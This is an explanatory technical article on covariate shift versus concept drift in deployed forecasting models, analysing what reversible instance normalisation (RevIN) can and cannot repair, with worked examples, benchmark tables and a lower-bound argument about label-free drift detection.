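# Covariate shift and concept drift: what input normalisation can and cannot fix in deployed predictive models

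## What is the difference between covariate shift and concept drift?

A predictive model is a function fitted to past examples and then applied to new ones. Each example pairs an input x, such as a town's electricity use over the past week, with an output y, such as its use over the following day. After deployment, the model receives inputs whose outputs nobody knows yet, and accurate predictions depend on new pairs arising in the same way as the old ones. This rarely stays true for long, and researchers call the change distribution shift.

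Covariate shift and concept drift are two forms of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs (covariates) change, but the output still depends on the input as it did before. Under concept drift, that dependence changes, so the same input now leads to a different output. Much practical work on forecasting relies on input normalisation, which rescales each input to a standard level and spread before the model processes it. This can bring unfamiliar inputs back into a familiar range, but it uses no information about the outputs, so whether it helps depends a good deal on which change has occurred.

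### Three ways for a joint distribution to change

Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, meaning the frequency with which each combination occurs. It always splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x)

The factor P(x) gives the frequency of each input, and P(y|x), the input-to-output mapping (or "mapping" for short), gives the distribution of outputs for a given input. The mapping is a distribution rather than a single output because two identical weeks of electricity use can be followed by days with rather different use.

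Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) write the training and test distributions as products that share P(y|x) and differ only in the distribution of x. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes.

One can also split the joint distribution as P(x, y) = P(x|y) · P(y), which is natural in classification, where y is a category. Label shift is a change in P(y), the proportions of the categories, while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each category, stays the same.

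*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a model that picks relevant articles from a stream of property news for a reader who wants a flat. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant, and those on holiday homes are not. If the portal hires a new editor, the writing style changes but the reader's interests do not, which is covariate shift. If a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, that is label shift. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses stop being relevant. This is concept drift, and it may happen without any change in the incoming articles.

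Label shift overlaps with concept drift because a change in the proportions of the categories also changes P(y|x), unless the categories never share an input. Suppose the word "garden" appears in 60% of articles on dwelling houses and 30% of articles on holiday homes. When the two kinds are equally common, an article containing the word is about dwelling houses with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 0.67. When dwelling houses make up 80% of the stream, the probability is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.06), or 0.89. The word is as frequent as before in each kind of article, but the mapping has changed, as follows from Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x). This change is easy to correct because the new proportions are the only new information needed to compute the new mapping.

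### The same town under two changes

In time-series forecasting, x and y are usually stretches of one series. The look-back window is the stretch of L past values that the forecaster receives, and the horizon is the stretch of H future values that it must predict. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, a study from the French electricity company EDF and the research institute Inria, pair look-back windows of 168 or 504 values with horizons of 24 to 504 on their real datasets. The usual score is the mean squared error, or MSE:

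MSE = (1/H) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the forecast for step i of the horizon, yᵢ is the true value, and we average the result over many windows. For a given look-back window, the forecast with the lowest expected MSE is the mean of all the horizons that could follow that window. The ideal forecaster therefore depends only on the mapping P(y | x), not on P(x).

Both changes can be illustrated with a model that uses one morning reading to predict one afternoon reading. In some town, afternoon demand has always been about 1.2 times morning demand, and morning demand in the training years was between 40 and 60 megawatts. The town then grows, and morning demand rises to between 60 and 80 megawatts. A morning of 70 megawatts is still followed by an afternoon of about 84, so only P(x) has changed.

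Suppose the town stays the same size but households install solar panels. The panels produce little power early in the morning and a lot after noon, which reduces afternoon demand on the grid. A morning of 50 megawatts used to precede an afternoon of 60, and now it precedes an afternoon of 35. The training data contains hundreds of mornings like this one. The model still forecasts 60, so its squared error is 25², or 625.

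Electricity consumption often rises over time, as Berthelier and colleagues note, and this growth can bring concept drift as well as covariate shift. Suppose a morning load of 50 megawatts once meant a working day, but in the larger town it means a quiet public holiday with a flat afternoon. The mapping from morning to afternoon load has then changed at 50 megawatts. The toy town avoids this problem only because its rule is the same on every kind of day.

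Vorrath and Hannam (2026), in *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows*, reported in September that rooftop panels had met 99.9% of supply in one Australian state and that grid demand had fallen to 2 megawatts. In the Canadian province of Alberta, the change has been gradual. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) describes small-scale panels there offsetting the growth in load that a rising population would have brought, and classes the result as incremental drift. It classes the COVID-19 lockdowns and a series of wildfires as sudden drift. Because population growth and panels push load in opposite directions, the yearly total can stay almost constant while the pattern of load over the day changes, which makes the drift hard to detect by monitoring totals.

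Whether an event counts as concept drift also depends on what the model receives as input. Let z stand for the town's installed solar capacity. Then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) · P(z|x), summed over the possible values of z.

Afternoon demand, given both the morning load x and the solar capacity z, may well follow the same law before and after the panels arrive. But capacity has risen, so P(z|x) has changed, and this changes the relationship between morning load alone and afternoon demand. If z is added to the inputs, the same event becomes a covariate shift, though possibly a severe one if no past town-year had so many panels. *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) compared two recurrent neural networks of the same design on hourly household data from Houston, with realistic solar profiles added. One received 168 hours of net load, which is demand minus solar output.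 The other also received the solar history, a crude forecast of the next hour's solar output and a flag for the presence of panels. Networks that receive only net load tend to make large errors around noon, and the extra signals steadied the forecasts. The comparison concerns information missing from the input, not a change over time, but missing information of this kind causes concept drift once its typical value changes.

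### Where the terms come from, and how they got tangled

The standard reference for covariate shift is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper concerns sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed cases are not representative of the population of interest. Shimodaira weighted each observation during fitting by the density of its input in the population divided by its density in the sample, so that under-represented cases count for more.

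Concept drift comes from a different community, which studies models that run on continuous data streams. Gama and colleagues define it broadly as any difference between the joint distributions at two points in time. They separate real concept drift, a change in p(y|X), from virtual drift, a change in p(X). They also found that earlier work defined virtual drift inconsistently, as an artefact of incomplete data, as a change that moves the boundary between classes, or as a change that does not affect the target concept. Their survey concentrates on real drift because it does not show up in the input distribution and methods for handling it typically need feedback on past predictions. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts*, use the same broad definition and warn that strategies built for real drift may not suit virtual drift.

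So a stream researcher can say "concept drift" and mean a change in the inputs only. Forecasting researchers inherited both vocabularies and have added to them. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) introduced the forecasting method ShifTS in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*. They use "temporal shift" when the marginal distributions change and the conditional ones do not, and "concept drift" only when the conditional distributions change and the marginals stay fixed. A footnote equates their concept drift with real drift as defined by Gama and colleagues, but that definition allows p(X) to change too. Taken literally, the narrower definition would exclude the solar town, because its afternoon readings have a new marginal distribution. Berthelier and colleagues also use "temporal shift", for a difference in P(x) between the training and test periods, but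 they don't require the mapping to stay the same.

*DeepBooTS*, a paper by Liang, Chen and colleagues on an ensemble forecaster, uses "concept drift" most broadly, for any mismatch between training and testing distributions. Its formulas describe a regression function f₀ changing to a new function fₜ, which is a change in the mapping from inputs to outputs. A few lines later, the paper measures that change by the ratio of new to old input variance, which is a property of P(x). Its first evidence of drift is that validation error rises while training error falls, but covariate shift, concept drift or overfitting could each produce that pattern.

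In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) make the opposite mistake. They give covariate shift as the formal name for non-stationarity, the tendency of a series' statistical properties to change over time, although they add "the broader distribution shift problem" as an alternative. The solar town is non-stationary by any definition, but its problem is not covariate shift.

Whatever label a shift has been given, it can be classified by asking which factor changed. In practice this means identifying x in the paper at hand, holding one value of x fixed, and asking whether the outputs that follow it are distributed as before. (Answering that from data is harder, and is a separate subject.) A classification that looks obvious sometimes turns out to be wrong by this test. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under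 Distribution Shift*, define both shifts by their factors, and list sensor replacement and recalibration among the causes of covariate shift because the underlying mechanism has not changed. But if a new sensor on a chemical process reads 10% too high, and y is the quality of the product, a reading of 55 now means what 50 used to mean, so the quality that follows a reading of 55 has changed. The mapping from reading to quality is therefore different, even though the chemistry is the same. If instead the faulty sensor records both the look-back window and the horizon, and the rule is proportional like the town's, both are scaled up by 10% and the mapping does not change.

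Huang and colleagues add that the two shifts are often impossible to separate in practice. That seems right, and it is a reason to use the terms to describe factors rather than to classify whole datasets.

### When covariate shift does harm

A change in the inputs need not hurt a model. If e(x) is a fixed model's average squared error on input x, its overall MSE is the sum of P(x) · e(x) over all inputs. Covariate shift changes only the weights P(x), whereas concept drift changes e(x). Suppose a forecaster has an average squared error of 4 on mild days and 100 on hot days. If hot days go from 10% of the year to 50%, its MSE rises from 13.6 to 52, even though its forecasts for each kind of day are no worse. Some of that 100 may be noise that no forecaster could remove, so the fair measure of harm is the excess error over the best possible forecast.

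That excess vanishes if the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true mapping exactly, and if there is enough training data to find that setting. Feng and Tian (2024) explain why in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on covariate shift. At each input x, the true parameters maximise the expected log-likelihood of the outputs, so they also maximise any weighted average of it over x. Changing P(x) only changes the weights, so the best parameters for the old inputs are also the best for the new ones. In linear regression, the extra squared error from estimating the parameters on n old examples shrinks in proportion to 1/n on both old and new inputs.

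How large n must be depends on how much the old inputs reveal about the parameters that matter for the new ones. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that the excess error is at most of the order of

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the old and new inputs, a measure of how sharply data of each kind pin down the parameters, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They also proved that no algorithm does better by more than a constant factor. For the growing town, with a single slope to estimate, the trace reduces to the mean of x² among new mornings divided by the mean of x² among old ones. With mornings near 70 instead of 50 that is roughly 4,900 / 2,500, so growth makes the town's history worth about half as much data. This is a modest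 price. The bound grows without limit, however, when the new inputs vary in some direction in which the old ones hardly varied at all.

Misspecification is the other source of harm, and more data does not cure it. Gogolashvili and colleagues give the textbook case of a straight line fitted to a quadratic function. Suppose y = x², with no noise, and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, with an MSE of 1/180, or about 0.006. If the inputs move to the range from 2 to 3, the same line has an MSE of about 17.3, even though the mapping from x to y has not changed. The best line for the new range is y = 5x − 37/6, which again has an MSE of 1/180. A model that allowed for a square term would have had no error in either range.

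Shimodaira's weights address this situation by moving the fit towards the line that is best for the new inputs. He found that unweighted fitting is optimal when the model is correct and the sample is large. The weights also require the training inputs to overlap with the new ones. In the example, no training input lies between 2 and 3, so the ratio's denominator is zero there and there is no data to reweight.

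Large neural networks can represent so many functions that Ge and colleagues consider them approximately well-specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity brings a model closer to that state and makes it more robust to covariate shift, but they caution that even very flexible models can be misspecified, for instance when the model can produce only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rates the theory of how misspecification and covariate shift interact as still immature. A flexible model can also be unreliable outside its training range. A network trained on mornings between 40 and 60 megawatts can match the town's rule closely in that range, but many curves that fit equally well there give different outputs at 70, where there are no training examples.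 Adding data from some larger towns would show which curve is right. For the town with solar panels, more of the old data would only reinforce the forecast of 60 megawatts after a 50-megawatt morning, when the actual afternoon figure is 35.

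## How does reversible instance normalisation work, and does it fix covariate shift?

A network trained on mornings between 40 and 60 megawatts may later encounter a 70-megawatt morning. Whether normalisation can bring that morning into the network's training range depends on which data the mean and standard deviation are calculated from.

### Why one mean and one standard deviation fail

Global standardisation takes one mean μ and one standard deviation σ over the whole training set. It converts every input value x to (x − μ)/σ, then multiplies the forecast by σ and adds μ back. Berthelier and colleagues describe it as the default in forecasting until recently. It helps because neural networks train more reliably when their inputs centre on zero and have similar spreads. But μ and σ stay fixed after training, while the series keeps changing.

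Suppose a series cycles through 10, 12, 14, 12 for the whole training period. Its mean is 12 and its standard deviation is 1.41, so the model trains on standardised values between −1.41 and 1.41. The series then jumps by 100 and cycles through 110, 112, 114, 112. Global standardisation turns these into 69.3, 70.7, 72.1 and 70.7, about fifty times as far from zero as the most extreme training values. Global standardisation only changes the units, like a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, so the gap between old and new data stays as large as before relative to the old spread.

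A single pair of statistics also works badly when one model serves many series. If the training set contains factories and households, the factories dominate σ, and a household's daily rise and fall is almost flat after standardisation. A new user whose size is unlike any in the training set causes the same problem as an existing user whose consumption has grown. Berthelier and colleagues call this a spatial shift and treat it as equally important to the shift over time.

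### The method step by step

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed computing the statistics afresh from every look-back window. Their method, RevIN, wraps a forecasting model, the backbone f, between two matching layers. For a window x₁, …, x_L it runs like this:

1. Compute the window's own mean and standard deviation: μₓ = (1/L) Σ xᵢ and σₓ = √((1/L) Σ (xᵢ − μₓ)²).
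2. Standardise each value: zᵢ = (xᵢ − μₓ) / σₓ.
3. Apply a learnable affine layer: z′ᵢ = γzᵢ + β. Training sets γ and β along with the backbone's parameters, and they are the same for every window.
4. Run the backbone: u = f(z′), which gives H values.
5. Invert the affine layer: vⱼ = (uⱼ − β) / γ.
6. Denormalise: ŷⱼ = σₓvⱼ + μₓ.

Kim and colleagues also add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero when a window is perfectly flat. Berthelier and colleagues divide by L − 1 instead of L in the variance, which changes σₓ slightly but doesn't affect anything that follows. Each variable has its own statistics and its own γ and β, so K variables add only 2K parameters. The official code, *RevIN*, implements the method as one layer that the user calls twice, in "norm" mode before the model and in "denorm" mode after it.

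Suppose the window is 10, 12, 14, 12 and the next value is 10. The window's mean is 12 and the deviations from it are −2, 0, 2, 0. Their squares average 2, so σₓ is 1.41, and the standardised window is −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the affine layer leaves these values unchanged. A backbone that has learned this cycle outputs −1.41, and denormalisation gives 1.41 × (−1.41) + 12 = 10.

The window 110, 112, 114, 112 has mean 112 and the same standard deviation, so the backbone again receives −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 and outputs −1.41. The last step now adds 112, and the forecast is 110. The window 100, 120, 140, 120 has mean 120 and standard deviation 14.1. The backbone's input and output are still the same, and the forecast is 14.1 × (−1.41) + 120 = 100.

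In all three cases the forecast has the right level and scale, although the backbone had no information about either. Without the last step, the output would be −1.41 in every case, which could mean 10, 110 or 100. Earlier methods normalised each input by its own statistics but did not reverse this on the output, so the model had to reconstruct the level from numbers that no longer contained it.

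The affine layer changes the scale on which the backbone works. With γ = 2 and β = 0.5, the same window becomes −2.33, 0.5, 3.33, 0.5. To forecast 10, the backbone must output −2.33, which the inverse layer turns back into −1.41.

### The location-scale property

The three forecasts agree because of a property that holds for any backbone, well trained or not. Leave out the affine layer for now and write the whole forecaster as

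F(x) = σₓ · f((x − μₓ)/σₓ) + μₓ

Multiply every value in the window by a positive number a, and add b. The mean becomes aμₓ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσₓ. Each standardised value is then

(axᵢ + b − aμₓ − b) / (aσₓ) = (xᵢ − μₓ) / σₓ

This is what it was before, so the backbone's output is also what it was before. Denormalisation now uses the new statistics:

F(ax + b) = aσₓ · f((x − μₓ)/σₓ) + aμₓ + b = aF(x) + b

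The number a must be positive because a standard deviation cannot be negative. With a = −1, the window 10, 12, 14, 12 becomes −10, −12, −14, −12, so its standardised values change sign and the backbone receives a different input. The small constant added to the variance also makes the property slightly inexact, but this matters only for windows that are almost flat.

The derivation still holds with the affine layer included, because the layer, the backbone f and the inverse layer together form a new backbone g(z) = (f(γz + β) − β)/γ, and the derivation works for any backbone. This is one reason to doubt that γ and β have much effect.

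For linear backbones one can say exactly which forecasters result. A linear model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values plus a constant. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that instance normalisation and denormalisation turn this into

F(x) = Ãx + cσₓ

where each row of the weight matrix Ã sums to 1, and the constants c now grow and shrink with the window's standard deviation. Because the weights sum to 1, raising all the inputs by 100 raises the forecast by exactly 100. "Repeat the value from four steps ago" is a forecaster of this kind, with weights 1, 0, 0, 0. "Ninety per cent of the last value" is not, and no choice of c can make it one. Toner and Darlow also proved that the set of possible forecasters is the same with the affine layer as without it.

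### When the repair is complete

The forecaster's predictions will be right after a shift only if two conditions hold. First, the shift must be a location-scale change, so that each new window is a familiar one moved up or down or stretched. Second, the true mapping must satisfy the same rule as the forecaster, meaning that if the horizon y follows the window x with some probability, ay + b follows ax + b with the same probability.

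Let m(x) be the best possible forecast, which is the mean horizon given x. If the mapping obeys the rule, m(ax + b) = a·m(x) + b, and therefore

F(ax + b) − m(ax + b) = a · (F(x) − m(x))

If a forecaster has no gap on the old windows, it has none on the new ones, however far they have shifted. Reversible instance normalisation therefore fully repairs this covariate shift without new data or retraining.

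Reversible instance normalisation can handle the growing town if the look-back window is longer than the toy model's single reading, because the standard deviation of one number is zero. Suppose the window covers yesterday morning, yesterday afternoon and this morning, with readings of 50, 60 and 50, and this afternoon's reading will be 60. After 40% growth, the readings in the window are 70, 84 and 70. Both windows standardise to −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71, so a backbone that outputs 1.41 for the old town also outputs 1.41 for the new one, and reversing the normalisation turns that into the correct forecast of 84.

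Even then the raw MSE can rise. The gap and the noise both scale with a, so the squared error scales with a². If a town's load doubles, fluctuations included, the MSE quadruples even though the model is no worse. Someone who monitors only the raw MSE might mistake this for concept drift.

Covariate shift implies that the mapping has not changed, but if no morning near 70 megawatts occurred in training, this does not help predict what follows such a morning. RevIN fills this gap by assuming that high windows behave like low ones moved up. This seems reasonable for the load of a growing town, but it is false for a room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees. The room cools from 25 and warms from 15, and normalisation removes the level needed to tell the two apart.

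Instance normalisation also cannot fully remove a shift that changes more than a window's mean and standard deviation. If the cycle speeds up and the window becomes 10, 14, 10, 14, it standardises to −1, 1, −1, 1, which is a new input to a backbone trained on −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0. Every normalised window has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but as Berthelier and colleagues point out, the training and test distributions can differ in any other way. They measured the difference with the energy distance, which is zero only when two distributions coincide. After normalisation, the distance between the training and test periods was exactly zero for the windows' means and standard deviations, but for whole windows it was still 0.64 on electricity data, 0.78 on solar data and 0.92 on road traffic. Two-dimensional maps of the windows also contained regions with test examples and no training examples.

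### The original results and a rerun

Kim and colleagues tested RevIN on three forecasters of the time: Informer (a transformer), N-BEATS (a stack of fully connected layers) and SCINet (a convolutional network). According to reading notes on the paper, *Reversible Instance Normalization For Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift*, the data included electricity use, air quality, stock-market series and readings from electrical transformers (the ETT datasets), with horizons of up to 40 days. The paper reported significant improvements, clearest at long horizons. Its plots showed training and test values that hardly overlapped before normalisation and overlapped well after it. By March 2026 the paper had 1,322 citations on Google Scholar, according to Berthelier and colleagues, while the best known of the later alternatives had fewer than 200 each.

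The errors in that paper are in globally standardised units. This is the usual benchmark set-up, and it means that the gains came on top of global standardisation. Jibao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Inner-Instance Normalization for Time Series Forecasting*, followed the same practice when they reran RevIN on the same three backbones, as a yardstick for a method of their own. These are their MSE figures for a horizon of 720 steps and a look-back window of 360:

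| Dataset | Informer | with RevIN | N-BEATS | with RevIN | SCINet | with RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.463 | 0.621 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.198 |
| Traffic | 1.026 | 1.113 | 0.544 | 0.495 | 0.527 | 0.494 |
| ETTh1 | 1.465 | 1.207 | 0.719 | 0.765 | 1.104 | 0.708 |

With RevIN, SCINet improved on all three datasets, N-BEATS improved on one and got worse on another, and Informer got worse on two. Informer's results on Electricity go against the original pattern, since RevIN cut its error from 0.258 to 0.146 at 24 steps but raised it at 720. Jibao and colleagues kept every backbone's default settings, so tuning might remove some of these declines.

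Other comparisons are similarly mixed. *ProbTS* (2023), a benchmark of forecasting models, found that RevIN improved most models at long horizons, did not reliably help several probabilistic models at short ones, and worsened two recurrent networks on the Traffic dataset. *CycleNet* (2024), which introduced a forecaster built around periodic patterns, reports large gains from RevIN on weather data and one of the ETT datasets, but worse results on solar power, probably because the long runs of zeros at night distort the window's mean. In *Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (2024), RevIN's effect on eight models ranged from a 6.1% improvement to a 6.3% loss. The losses were largest for the two linear models, which already have some detrending or normalisation built in. But these differences are no larger than 0.01, on scores with an uncertainty of 0.02 or 0.03, so they show little except that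 RevIN gave no large gain.

### Taking RevIN apart

None of these comparisons shows which part of RevIN accounts for its effect. Berthelier and colleagues examined this in 2026 by training the same model with different normalisations and keeping everything else the same. They used PatchTST, a transformer that processes a series in short segments, on three real datasets (Electricity, Solar and Traffic) and a synthetic one made of noisy sine waves on rising or falling trends. The test windows came from later dates and from users or sensors absent from training. Each figure is the mean of five random seeds, except for the two longest Traffic settings, which were run only once. They discarded constant windows, which arise when missing values are replaced with zeros and which make the normalised values extremely large.

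The table gives test MSE in the data's original units. The models in both instance-normalisation columns have no affine layer, and they differ in where training computes the loss.

| Dataset | Look-back–horizon | Instance, loss in normalised space | Instance, loss in data units | Global standardisation | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168–24 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 23.55 | 61.16 |
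| Electricity | 504–24 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 22.32 | 60.82 |
| Electricity | 504–168 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 21.33 | 60.27 |
| Electricity | 504–504 | 0.87 | 1.23 | 23.04 | 60.82 |
| Solar | 168–24 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 2.35 | 2.74 |
| Solar | 504–24 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 2.20 | 2.74 |
| Solar | 504–168 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 3.24 | 2.54 |
| Solar | 504–504 | 2.06 | 2.13 | 3.59 | 2.52 |
| Traffic | 168–24 | 7.27 | 7.30 | 6.51 | 14.44 |
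| Traffic | 504–24 | 6.72 | 6.77 | 6.02 | 19.60 |
| Traffic | 504–168 | 8.09 | 8.13 | 6.87 | 18.75 |
| Traffic | 504–504 | 8.26 | 8.29 | 6.99 | 17.87 |
| Synthetic | 40–10 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 1,500 | 3.6 million |
| Synthetic | 100–20 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 5,600 | 3.3 million |
| Synthetic | 100–100 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 11,000 | 3.3 million |

Compared with no normalisation, instance normalisation cut the MSE by an average of 70.6% with the loss in data units and 71.3% with the loss in normalised space. This is a weak baseline, since PatchTST did not converge on the Electricity dataset without normalisation. The paper reports an average gain of 6.97% for global standardisation, but the rows of its table average about 51%.

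Compared with global standardisation, instance normalisation (with the loss in normalised space) reduced the error on Solar by 40 to 45% and made the error on Electricity 26 to 43 times smaller. Much of the Electricity gain comes from differences between users rather than change over time. Before any normalisation, the energy distance between the window statistics of two groups of Electricity users was 20.66, against 3.01 between the training and test periods. For users already in the training set, errors at later dates were only 2.6 to 4.8 times lower than under global standardisation. A model that will forecast new customers should therefore gain more from RevIN than one that follows the same customers over time.

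The linear forecaster DLinear gave similar results, with average gains of 31.9% for the loss in data units and 40.7% for the loss in normalised space. On Electricity, DLinear did about seven times worse on new users with global standardisation than with no normalisation. A linear model can express the same functions with or without global standardisation, so the difference must come from training. However, Fu and Yang found that RevIN can raise the MSE by up to 683% on datasets with many outliers.

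The affine layer had almost no effect. With PatchTST, the results with and without it differed by at most 0.01 on new users, and by at most 0.06, on an error of about 11, for users in the training set. Kim and colleagues had assumed that the horizon's mean and standard deviation differ from the window's by a fixed amount, but γ and β cannot learn this gap alone. Suppose that in normalised space the horizon has mean δ and standard deviation λ. For the inverse layer to recover the horizon, the backbone's output must have mean β + γδ and standard deviation γλ, while its input has mean β and standard deviation γ. The backbone therefore has to learn the gap itself, whatever γ and β are. Some later methods remove this obstacle by using an output layer that differs from the input layer. Berthelier and colleagues also found that real series rarely have a fixed gap. *How Much Can Time-related Features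 Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) had already dropped the affine layer because it added parameters and brought no clear benefit.

The choice of loss mattered more than the affine layer, at least on Electricity. RevIN as Kim and colleagues defined it compares the denormalised forecast with the truth. For each step of the horizon this gives

(ŷ − y)² = σₓ² · (v − (y − μₓ)/σₓ)²

so each window's error in normalised space counts in proportion to its variance. If a factory's load has a standard deviation of 100 and a household's has a standard deviation of 1, the same relative error counts 10,000 times as much for the factory. Computing the loss in normalised space removes the factor σₓ², and the two count equally. On Electricity this lowered the test error by 29 to 43%. On Solar the gain was at most 4%, on Traffic it was below 1%, and on the synthetic data there was none.

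This improvement is surprising because the test score is still in the original units, so the factories dominate it. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that a model generalises better when small and large series carry the same weight in training. The results across datasets fit this idea, since the gain is large only where users differ enormously in size. However, Berthelier and colleagues did not test it separately.

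Instance normalisation generally does better than global standardisation, but on Traffic it raised the error by 12 to 18% across all four settings. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two shorter settings had five seeds, global standardisation also did better on sensors from the training set, and instance normalisation raised the error by 11 to 17% with DLinear.

Berthelier and colleagues explain the result by noting that Traffic has little shift to begin with, and that instance normalisation increases the distance between training and test inputs, from 0.32 to 0.92 over time. It is plausible that Traffic has little shift, but the distances are weak evidence for it. Energy distance depends on the units, so global standardisation multiplies it on Traffic by the same factor of 4.3 over time (0.32 to 1.39) and between sensors (0.99 to 4.29). Yet global standardisation gives better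 forecasts than instance normalisation. It is fairer to compare the two normalised versions, because both have a spread of about 1. Instance normalisation then gives a closer match between training and test inputs on Traffic (0.92 against 1.39 over time) but worse forecasts, while on Electricity it gives a poorer match (0.64 against 0.05) but far better forecasts.

The similarity of training and test inputs is therefore a poor guide to which normalisation will forecast better. *ProbTS* offers a simpler explanation for RevIN's poorer results on Traffic in its experiments, namely that RevIN helps by removing shifts caused by trends, and Traffic has few of these. When a sensor's level hardly changes between training and deployment, normalising each window helps little, and the level it removes may still help to predict the next few hours.

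## Why can input normalisation not repair a changed mapping?

On the Traffic dataset, instance normalisation reduced accuracy somewhat, but a better choice of statistics restored it. When the mapping changes, no choice of statistics can remove all the error, and a short calculation gives the minimum that remains.

### Equal windows get equal forecasts

Normalising, predicting and denormalising together form one function of the look-back window, the F(x) of the location-scale property, called h(x) from here on. The mean and standard deviation come from the window, and in a frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change after deployment, the backbone f is fixed. The forecast therefore depends only on the window, so the same window gives the same forecast in 2020 and in 2026.

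The backbone learned to output −1.41 for the earlier window 10, 12, 14, 12, which gives a forecast of 10. If the same window now leads to 14, the correct normalised output is +1.41. The backbone still receives the same input, so the forecast stays at 10, with a squared error of 16.

The location-scale property extends this mistake to new levels and scales, just as it did correct forecasts. The window 100, 120, 140, 120 gives the backbone the same input, so the forecast is 100. If the next value is now 140, the squared error is 1,600.

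Other kinds of normalisation have the same limit. Global standardisation and RevIN's affine layer introduce only numbers that are fixed after training. If the mean were replaced with a median, or a second network predicted the denormalisation statistics from the window, the result would still be a function of x.

### How much error must remain

Let f₀(x) be the best forecast for the window x in the old period and f₁(x) the best forecast for it in the new one. In either period, the excess error of h(x) is its squared gap from the best forecast. Suppose the two periods are equally long and each window is as common in one as in the other. Then the excess error of any fixed function, averaged over the two periods, is at least one quarter of the mean of (f₁ − f₀)². The proof takes two lines, which hold at every x:

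½(h − f₀)² + ½(h − f₁)² = (h − (f₀ + f₁)/2)² + ¼(f₁ − f₀)²

≥ ¼(f₁ − f₀)²

Multiplying out both sides confirms the first line. The second line follows from dropping a square, which cannot be negative. Averaging over x gives the result. For a horizon of many steps, the argument applies to each step and therefore to the MSE.

In the example, f₀ is 10 and f₁ is 14, so the bound is 16/4 = 4. The old forecast of 10 has an excess of 0 in the old period and 16 in the new one, an average of 8. The best fixed forecast is 12, which is wrong in both periods but has an excess of 4 in each, so it meets the bound exactly.

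A model trained on both periods together learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, because the mean minimises the MSE. Berthelier and colleagues point out that a changed mapping therefore causes problems in training as well as in deployment. They also show a real example from the Electricity data, where one user has similar look-back windows followed by different horizons.

The factor of one quarter comes from giving the two periods equal weight. If a share w of all forecasts falls in the new period, the factor is w(1 − w), and the best fixed forecast is (1 − w)f₀ + w·f₁. With w = 0.9, that forecast is 13.6 and the average excess is 1.44. As the new period goes on, the best fixed forecast approaches 14, so a new function can do very well. But learning that the forecast should now be 14 requires information beyond the window 10, 12, 14, 12.

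The bound also requires the same window to occur in both periods. If a window occurs in only one, a flexible function can give the right answer for it without compromising between the periods. This condition explains most of the cases in which normalisation seems to do better than the bound allows.

### Why the inputs give no warning

A method that adapts during deployment could escape the bound if it could detect that the period had changed. When P(x) is the same in both periods, a method that uses only inputs cannot detect this. Any statistic it computes, such as a mean, a distance between old and new inputs, or the model's own confidence, is a function of the inputs, so it has the same distribution before and after the drift. An alarm based on such a statistic therefore goes off as often when the mapping has changed as when it has not.

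The lower bound therefore also applies to adaptive methods. Suppose two worlds have identical inputs, but 10 follows the window in one and 14 follows it in the other. A method that uses only inputs behaves the same way in both, so by the same algebra its excess error, averaged over the two worlds, is at least 4.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this case with data on 1.37 million real loans made over 11 years through the credit platform Lending Club. The experiment altered the applicants' features alone, the features together with the outcomes, or the outcomes alone. Four monitors tracked the features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence, without using outcomes. Altering the features raised the population stability index, a measure of how far a distribution has moved, by up to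 1.84 for the features and 0.92 for the scores, where a common industry rule of thumb treats 0.2 as drift. When only the outcomes changed, none of the monitors changed at all in any time window.

That zero follows from the design, since the monitors never use the outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the structure of the problem. The mixed case is more informative for practice. It used the same altered features as the features-only case, so the monitors could detect a change but could not show whether the mapping had changed too. In consumer credit, the outcomes needed to determine this can take 12 to 36 months to arrive. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that, without labels, one can detect drift in the inputs, or in the inputs and the mapping together, but not in the mapping alone.

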